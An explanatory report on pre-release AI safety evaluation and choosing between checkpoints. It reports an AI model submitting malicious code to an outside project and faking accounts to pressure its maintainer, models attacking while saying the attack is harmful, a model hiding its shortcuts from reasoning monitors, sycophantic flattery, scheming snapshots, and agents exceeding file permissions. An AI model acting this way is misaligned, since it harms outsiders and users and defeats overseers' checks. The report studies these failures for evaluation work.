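Part of the instability comes from answers that are neither harmful nor clear refusals, such as gibberish. On the free-text suites, a harmful answer scores 0, a safe one 1 and an ambiguous one 0.5. The following hypothetical models show how much the last choice can matter:

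| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 40% | 60% |
| Ambiguous answers | 50% | 5% |
| Harmful answers | 10% | 35% |
| Score if ambiguous answers count as 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Score if they count as harmful | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Score if they count as safe | 0.90 | 0.65 |

Model A is slightly ahead on safety under the usual scoring, far ahead if ambiguous answers count as safe, and far behind if they count as harmful. It may appear safe only because it can't write a coherent answer.

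In a comparison of 16 of the real models, GPT-4o judged about 55% of HarmBench answers to be ambiguous. Depending on how these answers were treated, a model's best and worst ranks differed by an average of 7.4 places. On Simple Safety Tests, where 6% of answers were ambiguous, the average difference was 0.75 places. Replacing GPT-4o with a Llama model as the judge left 75% of the HarmBench labels and 81% of the Simple Safety Tests labels unchanged.

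Ambiguous answers are probably a smaller problem for large models, which gave far fewer of them on AirBench. But they could affect comparisons between checkpoints of a small model, whose answers may become clearer as training continues. The safety score could then change because the model's writing has improved, even if its behaviour is no safer. To check, evaluators would need to look at the shares of harmful, safe and ambiguous answers separately.

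#### Multiple choice and free text

BBQ is easier to score than the other suites because each answer is a letter that a program can check. Its scores also rose more consistently with model size. In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models were more accurate on BBQ, while on AirBench some small GPT-2 models scored higher than larger ones. This comparison can't show whether the multiple-choice format made BBQ's scores more consistent, because BBQ tests bias and the others mostly test responses to harmful requests.

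A multiple-choice score can also mislead when a model answers in the wrong format. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B often wrote a word such as "Okay" where BBQ required a letter, so its accuracy was close to zero. Someone looking only at the score could mistake poor formatting for severe bias. Testing the same models on the same situations, once with fixed options and once with free text, would give a cleaner comparison.

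### Knowing the answer and acting on it

Even a clear and correct answer about safety may not predict what a model does during a long task. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test. The model then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm resulted.

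The institute's technical report, by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, compares answers and actions in reconstructions of the incident. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the full record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then did two things separately:

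- They let the model continue its task for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions.
- They asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

After receiving about four additional pieces of information, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and against the rules. But even with all 16, it still continued the attack in every sample.

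When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked far less often, in 3 of 25 samples. Those remaining attacks are still worrying, but the drop suggests that the model responded more to an explicit prohibition than to facts from which it should have inferred one.

Six of the seven Anthropic and OpenAI models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question they were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

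#### Similar answers, different attack rates

The same researchers also ran a separate evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. All seven models in the table had consistently said in the reconstructions that attacking would cause harm:

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code |
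|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |

The scenarios differed from the reconstructions, so the two sets of results don't match case by case. Still, a question that all seven models answer correctly can't identify the one that attacks in 60% of runs. The contrast between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 is especially relevant to checkpoint selection because a developer may have to choose between versions that give the same answers but behave very differently.

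Behavioural tests also have to resemble the conditions of use. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that the exercise might be a test of its alignment. Anthropic's newer models were much more likely to suspect this, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the newer models' lower attack rate comes from that suspicion. GPT-5.5 had an attack rate of zero, but it mainly cited practical obstacles when it stopped short of an attack, so it might go further in a setting where attacking was easier.

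A checkpoint that passes an ordinary test can still fail under adversarial prompts. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B responded to such prompts much like the fully trained, misaligned version. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did better, about as well as the same model trained on secure code.

### Failures too rare to appear in testing

Passing every trial still leaves room for failures that matter in large-scale use. If a model fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

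$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Zero failures in 300 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, a model would fail about 10,000 times in a million uses. Lowering the upper limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, in conditions representative of actual use.

A short test may not show which of two checkpoints is safer. Suppose one fails once in 10,000 uses and the other once in 500. If each is tested 300 times, there is a 53% chance that neither fails, and the results give no reason to prefer the safer one.

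When a developer tests many checkpoints, the one with the fewest failures may just have been lucky, as may the one with the highest success rate. If ten checkpoints all fail 1% of the time, each has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 40%. A developer who kept that checkpoint would need to run new trials before concluding that it was safer than the others.

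To show that a proxy measurement predicts failures at a rate of one in 100,000, researchers need a reliable measurement of failures at that rate, which requires the large number of trials that the proxy was supposed to replace. They can test the proxy on more common failures, but then they have to assume that the same relationship holds for the rarer failures, which they haven't measured.

#### Forecasting from near misses

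Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make the strongest case for extrapolation. Their method uses more information than a simple count of failures. A query might produce a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, so a single safe answer hides some remaining risk. They call this probability the query's elicitation probability. The forecast takes four steps:

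1. Collect a sample of queries from the same source as the queries the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability.
3. Fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities.
4. Extend the curve to predict the worst query in a much larger set.

If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds, the curve has the form

$$-\ln Q(n) = K n^{-\beta}$$

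where the fit determines $K$ and $\beta$. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\ln Q$ by the same factor. In this hypothetical example, the factor is 0.75:

| One query in | $-\ln Q$ | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% | Forecast |

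The worst query in a test of 1,000 would produce a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, so the test would probably find no harmful answers. In a deployment with 100,000 queries, the worst one is forecast to produce a harmful answer about once in 50 attempts.

Small risks can also add up across many queries, even if none is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 0.002% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 86%.

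Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their prediction was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all their settings, 72% of predictions were that close, but some were much further off. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted one curve to all the queries.

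Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a program can compute in a single forward pass. This measure misses answers that give the same instructions in different words. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled 100 or more full answers per query and searched them for key terms. The forecasts remained accurate, and for the worst query they were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. They were also right 75% of the time about whether the worst query's probability would exceed one half.

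The researchers then forecast how often a model would choose an unsafe option under different system prompts, which are the developer's standing instructions. The multiple-choice questions tested whether the model would seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. For unsafe choices that hadn't appeared in the test sample, the forecast frequency was off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. The researchers warn that the answers might not reflect behaviour in open-ended tasks.

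#### What the forecast assumes

The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. Attackers who learn from earlier attempts would break this assumption, as would users who apply the model to new kinds of work. The ten highest probabilities must also be far enough into the tail of the distribution to reveal its shape. Since the fit uses only ten points, a different sample of queries can give a noticeably different forecast.

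Someone also has to specify the harmful behaviour in advance. The method can estimate how often a known failure will appear in a larger deployment, but it can't detect a failure that nobody thought to score. The deployments in these experiments were at most about 1,000 times as large as the test sets, and the researchers haven't tested whether the curve extends to billions of queries.

For software agents, the savings could be much smaller, because a single forward pass can't give the probability that a model will attack someone after 50 turns of using tools. An evaluator would have to run each scenario repeatedly, and 1,000 scenarios with 100 runs each would take 100,000 rollouts for every checkpoint. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing the number of rollouts by stopping early on scenarios that are unlikely to be among the riskiest.

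The forecasts also haven't been tested on choosing the safer of several checkpoints. The closest experiment tested whether they could predict which of two models would find the most dangerous query within a fixed computing budget. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more frequent winner. They were right 79% of the time when the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100. If choosing between checkpoints is similarly difficult, forecasts may help identify a checkpoint that is far more dangerous than another, but they would be a weak guide to smaller differences.

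## Combining cheap checks with full safety evaluations before release

Quick measurements can't yet show which checkpoint is safest, but no developer can run every long evaluation on every checkpoint. The large AI companies and the European Union therefore combine the two. Developers run automated tests often and add slower tests, many involving outside experts, when a result or a stage of development warrants them.

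### Tiered testing in company frameworks and EU rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has a High threshold, above which a model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, above which it needs them during development too. The process has four steps:

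1. OpenAI runs "Scalable Evaluations" on every covered model. These are automated tests of proxies for the dangerous capability, and each has a score, fixed in advance, that indicates the model may have reached a threshold.
2. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders.
3. If the scores stay below the indicative levels, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability. It can also decide that the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for a "Deep Dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to draw out harmful help.
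4. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but that passing them doesn't establish that the model has it. For example, a model that fails textbook questions about laboratory work probably can't guide a novice through an experiment, but one that answers them all might still give poor practical help. A low score also depends on how hard the testers tried to elicit the capability, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

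OpenAI's model Astra went through both stages in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that internal evaluations and expert assessments couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It began monitoring all use of Astra with tools while it collected more evidence. On 1 September, it concluded that the model met the Critical threshold (*Path to Astra*).

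That decision still used the April 2025 framework, but OpenAI is revising it. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under that proposal, checkpoints in the middle of training would need their own evidence.

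Anthropic has used a similar sequence. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it used automated tests to help determine whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed. If the model was, or if six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated, Anthropic carried out a comprehensive assessment. According to the system card for two models released that year, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under the less strict Level 2.

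Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) dates the framework's third version to September 2025 and lists weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation as the main areas. For weapons, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes fixed question sets, independent outside testing and a check for whether the model deliberately underperforms.

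The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies the same idea to models with systemic risk. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers run lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points, complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market, and keep monitoring it afterwards. A trigger point could be a certain amount of training computation or a new stage of development. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that the code is voluntary, since developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's powers to demand information, inspect models or recall them took effect on 2 August 2026.

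These thresholds mostly concern what a model can do. Two late checkpoints from one training run may have almost the same capabilities but behave differently, and a capability threshold would then not help a developer choose between them. The results for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 suggest that closely related models can differ in this way.

### When the tested version isn't the released one

OpenAI runs its capability tests on a version that almost never refuses, because refusals could hide what the model can do. If this version can't plan a cyberattack, the released one probably can't either. But OpenAI has to test the released model itself to find out how often it refuses to help.

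Sometimes the release schedule leads a company to evaluate a slightly earlier checkpoint than the one it releases. xAI reports in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) that it ran all its evaluations on a "near-final release checkpoint". The final training steps probably didn't change the model's knowledge of chemistry much, but it is less safe to assume the same of its behaviour. Ordinary final training is unlikely to do as much harm as fine-tuning on insecure code, but Schreiber and Goldstein's runs showed that behaviour can change within a few dozen steps.

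Results for several snapshots can show whether a problem is growing or disappearing. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 covers earlier snapshots as well as the final model. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, advised against deploying an early snapshot because of how often it schemed and deceived. Anthropic attributed this behaviour largely to a problem that it reduced later in training. A bad early result therefore doesn't mean the final model is unsafe, but the developer needs to repeat the test to show that the fix worked.

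Some evidence suggests that earlier snapshots can be informative. In an informal research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together seem to produce most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, while later stages such as reinforcement learning seem to contribute less. If so, a test after supervised fine-tuning would be a useful preview of the released model. The team warns that this may not hold for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini.

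OpenAI's framework doesn't ordinarily require extra safety measures for a fine-tuned, distilled or compressed version of a model below the High threshold, unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in capability. This is a sensible way to save effort on capability tests. The same rule would be risky for behaviour tests, because fine-tuning can make a model behave worse without making it more capable.

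The product also includes more than the model's weights. xAI adds a fixed safety prompt and input filters to Grok 4 Fast in its API, and either could change the evaluation results. A developer can check for differences by running the tested version and the complete product on the same scenarios.

### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's review.

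The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including more recent data and new uses of feedback and memory. One change rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the offline evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their ratings and usage with other users'. Those who received it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. The release process had no sycophancy test, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

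OpenAI put more weight on the user results and released the update. By Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, something was clearly wrong. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

The A/B test already used real people in real conversations, so more realistic trials alone wouldn't have solved this problem. But the test measured approval, and people often approve of flattery. Thumbs-up ratings had also helped train the model, so good ratings in the A/B test weren't independent evidence that the training had gone well.

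In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised changes to training, broader evaluations and more user testing before release. In its later, more specific account, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planning an optional early-testing phase for some updates, and giving more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or personality, even if the only evidence is a proxy measure or an expert's judgement and the A/B results look good.

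An expert's unease is hard to measure, and some warnings will be false alarms. A reasonable response is to delay the release long enough to test the concern. In this case, testers could have given both versions the same bad plans and counted how often each praised them.

### What pressure does to a safety score

Training a model to improve a safety score can make the score less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by reading the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model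 writes in its reasoning.

Choosing between finished checkpoints puts less pressure on a score, because it can't create behaviour that none of them has. If safety and the score both follow a bell curve across $n$ independent checkpoints, choosing the best score improves safety on average by

$$\text{gain} = \rho\,m_n\,\sigma$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and safety, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of safety across the checkpoints, and $m_n$ is how many standard deviations the best of $n$ scores lies above the mean. For ten checkpoints, $m_n$ is about 1.54. If their failure rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and $\rho$ is 0.5, choosing by score lowers the expected failure rate by about 1.5 points. An imperfect score is therefore still useful for selection, as long as its correlation with safety is positive.

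Training can change $\rho$. A model that learns to stop mentioning its shortcuts scores better without becoming safer, so the old correlation no longer applies. Selection can also favour concealment, but only if a checkpoint already conceals its behaviour. Suppose one checkpoint takes 50 shortcuts and mentions 45, while another takes 60 and mentions 30. Choosing the checkpoint with fewer mentions would select the second, which takes more shortcuts and hides half of them.

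Repeated selection gradually becomes more like training. Suppose a developer makes ten variants of a model, keeps the one with the best safety score, makes ten more from it, and continues for 20 rounds. The final model results from one of $10^{20}$ possible paths, and anything that raises the score has had 20 chances to accumulate. The same can happen less deliberately when a team keeps adjusting its training data until the safety tests look good.

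Readers of a safety report need to know how the developer used each test. Anthropic's (2025) pilot sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4, for example, discusses how early alignment evaluations influenced training.

An evaluation can stay useful even after developers work to improve a model's results on it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after it failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI built new evaluations from those incidents and reports that improving the model's results on them also made it behave more safely in real use. The evidence came from observing that use, separately from the evaluations.

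### The cost argument for cheap tests

Developers have good reasons to rely on automated tests for much of this work. OpenAI says it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major training run, so its evaluations have to keep up. A weekly automated test can also show roughly when a problem began, while a thorough test at the end of training might find it months later.

Tests that take little compute can be better at finding rare failures because a developer can run many more of them. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 requests, 300 long scenarios will probably miss it, while 100,000 short prompts would almost certainly produce it at least once, provided that short prompts can trigger it.

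OpenAI's Deployment Simulation shows how accurately a relatively cheap test can predict a model's behaviour after release. According to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply, has the new candidate write a replacement, and checks it for unwanted behaviour. AI Brief (2026) reports that the study used about 1.3 million conversations and that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. A forecast of ten failures per 100,000 messages would typically mean a true number between about seven and 15.

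AlgeriaTech reports that the method also correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard benchmarks. This is strong evidence for replacing some hand-written tests with samples of real use. Before one release, the method revealed a new kind of misbehaviour, "calculator hacking", that the usual tests had missed.

The simulation is still partly open-loop, because the candidate model continues a conversation that an older model helped write. Replacing one reply may not show that a sycophantic model would have led the user to a worse outcome over 20 messages. For coding agents, OpenAI addresses part of this problem by simulating the results of tool calls.

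The method also can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the sycophancy release. If each sent just one message a week, a failure at that rate would occur 2,500 times a week.

Developers can save money by using expensive checks only where cheap ones raise a concern. OpenAI's system for monitoring its models during training and testing starts with small detectors that read the network's internal activity at every token. The detectors pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computation. Even so, OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Checking everything with the most expensive investigators would presumably cost far more.

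### A worked decision for three checkpoints

Suppose a developer has three late checkpoints of a coding agent, P, Q and R, and wants to release one. Before seeing any results, the developer sets two rules. Any checkpoint that sends a password to an outsider is disqualified. The agent must also stay inside the folder it has permission to change, with the 95% interval for its failure rate on long tasks entirely below 3%.

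The cheap tests give these hypothetical results:

| Measurement | P | Q | R | How the developer uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.47 | To order the queue |
| Harmful answers to 400 written requests | 3 | 5 | 4 | To order the queue |
| Score on an automated hacking test | 41% | 43% | 42% | To request expert testing at 60% or above |
| Shortcuts mentioned in its reasoning, share of tasks | 2% | 6% | 5% | To find cases to read, not to rank checkpoints |
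| Short simulated tasks in which it sent out a password, of 50 | 0 | 0 | 6 | To reject a checkpoint |

Someone reads the six password cases to check that the simulator worked properly. The developer then rejects R, because good scores elsewhere can't make up for these leaks. The zeros for P and Q don't show that those checkpoints are safe, because 50 tasks could easily miss an occasional leak.

P goes first in the queue for full safety evaluation because it has the lowest loss and the fewest harmful answers, but the differences are too small to reject Q. P's low rate of mentioned shortcuts doesn't count in its favour, because it may take shortcuts without mentioning them.

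Both checkpoints now need fresh behavioural tests, because loss and written answers can't support the claims that the agent respects its permissions over a long task, reports honestly on its work and doesn't flatter users who propose bad plans. To test permissions, the developer runs each checkpoint on 300 long tasks with simulated tools. P changes files outside its folder in 14 of them and Q in 3. P fails the rule, with an interval of 2.8% to 7.7%, and Q only just passes, with an interval of 0.3% to 2.9%. Q also does well on the honesty and flattery tests, and neither checkpoint sends out a password.

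The developer used these 300 tasks to choose Q, so Q's result on them may be partly luck. For the final test, people outside the training team have written another 1,000 tasks, which nobody has used to train the model, choose checkpoints or adjust the scoring. The developer runs these tasks once, on the exact version customers will get, including its standing instructions, tools and filters.

Q leaves its folder in 12 of the 1,000 tasks, or 1.2%, with an interval of 0.7% to 2.1%, and never sends out a password. This meets both rules, but Q could still leak passwords in up to about 0.3% of similar tasks. Expert testers also use Q, and if they suspect a problem, the developer delays the release and tests for it.

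The two rounds took 1,600 long runs. Running all three checkpoints through both sets would have taken 3,900, and would have used the sealed tasks to make the choice as well as to check it. If Q had failed the final test, developers could still have used the 1,000 sealed tasks for development, but the next candidate would have needed a new sealed set.
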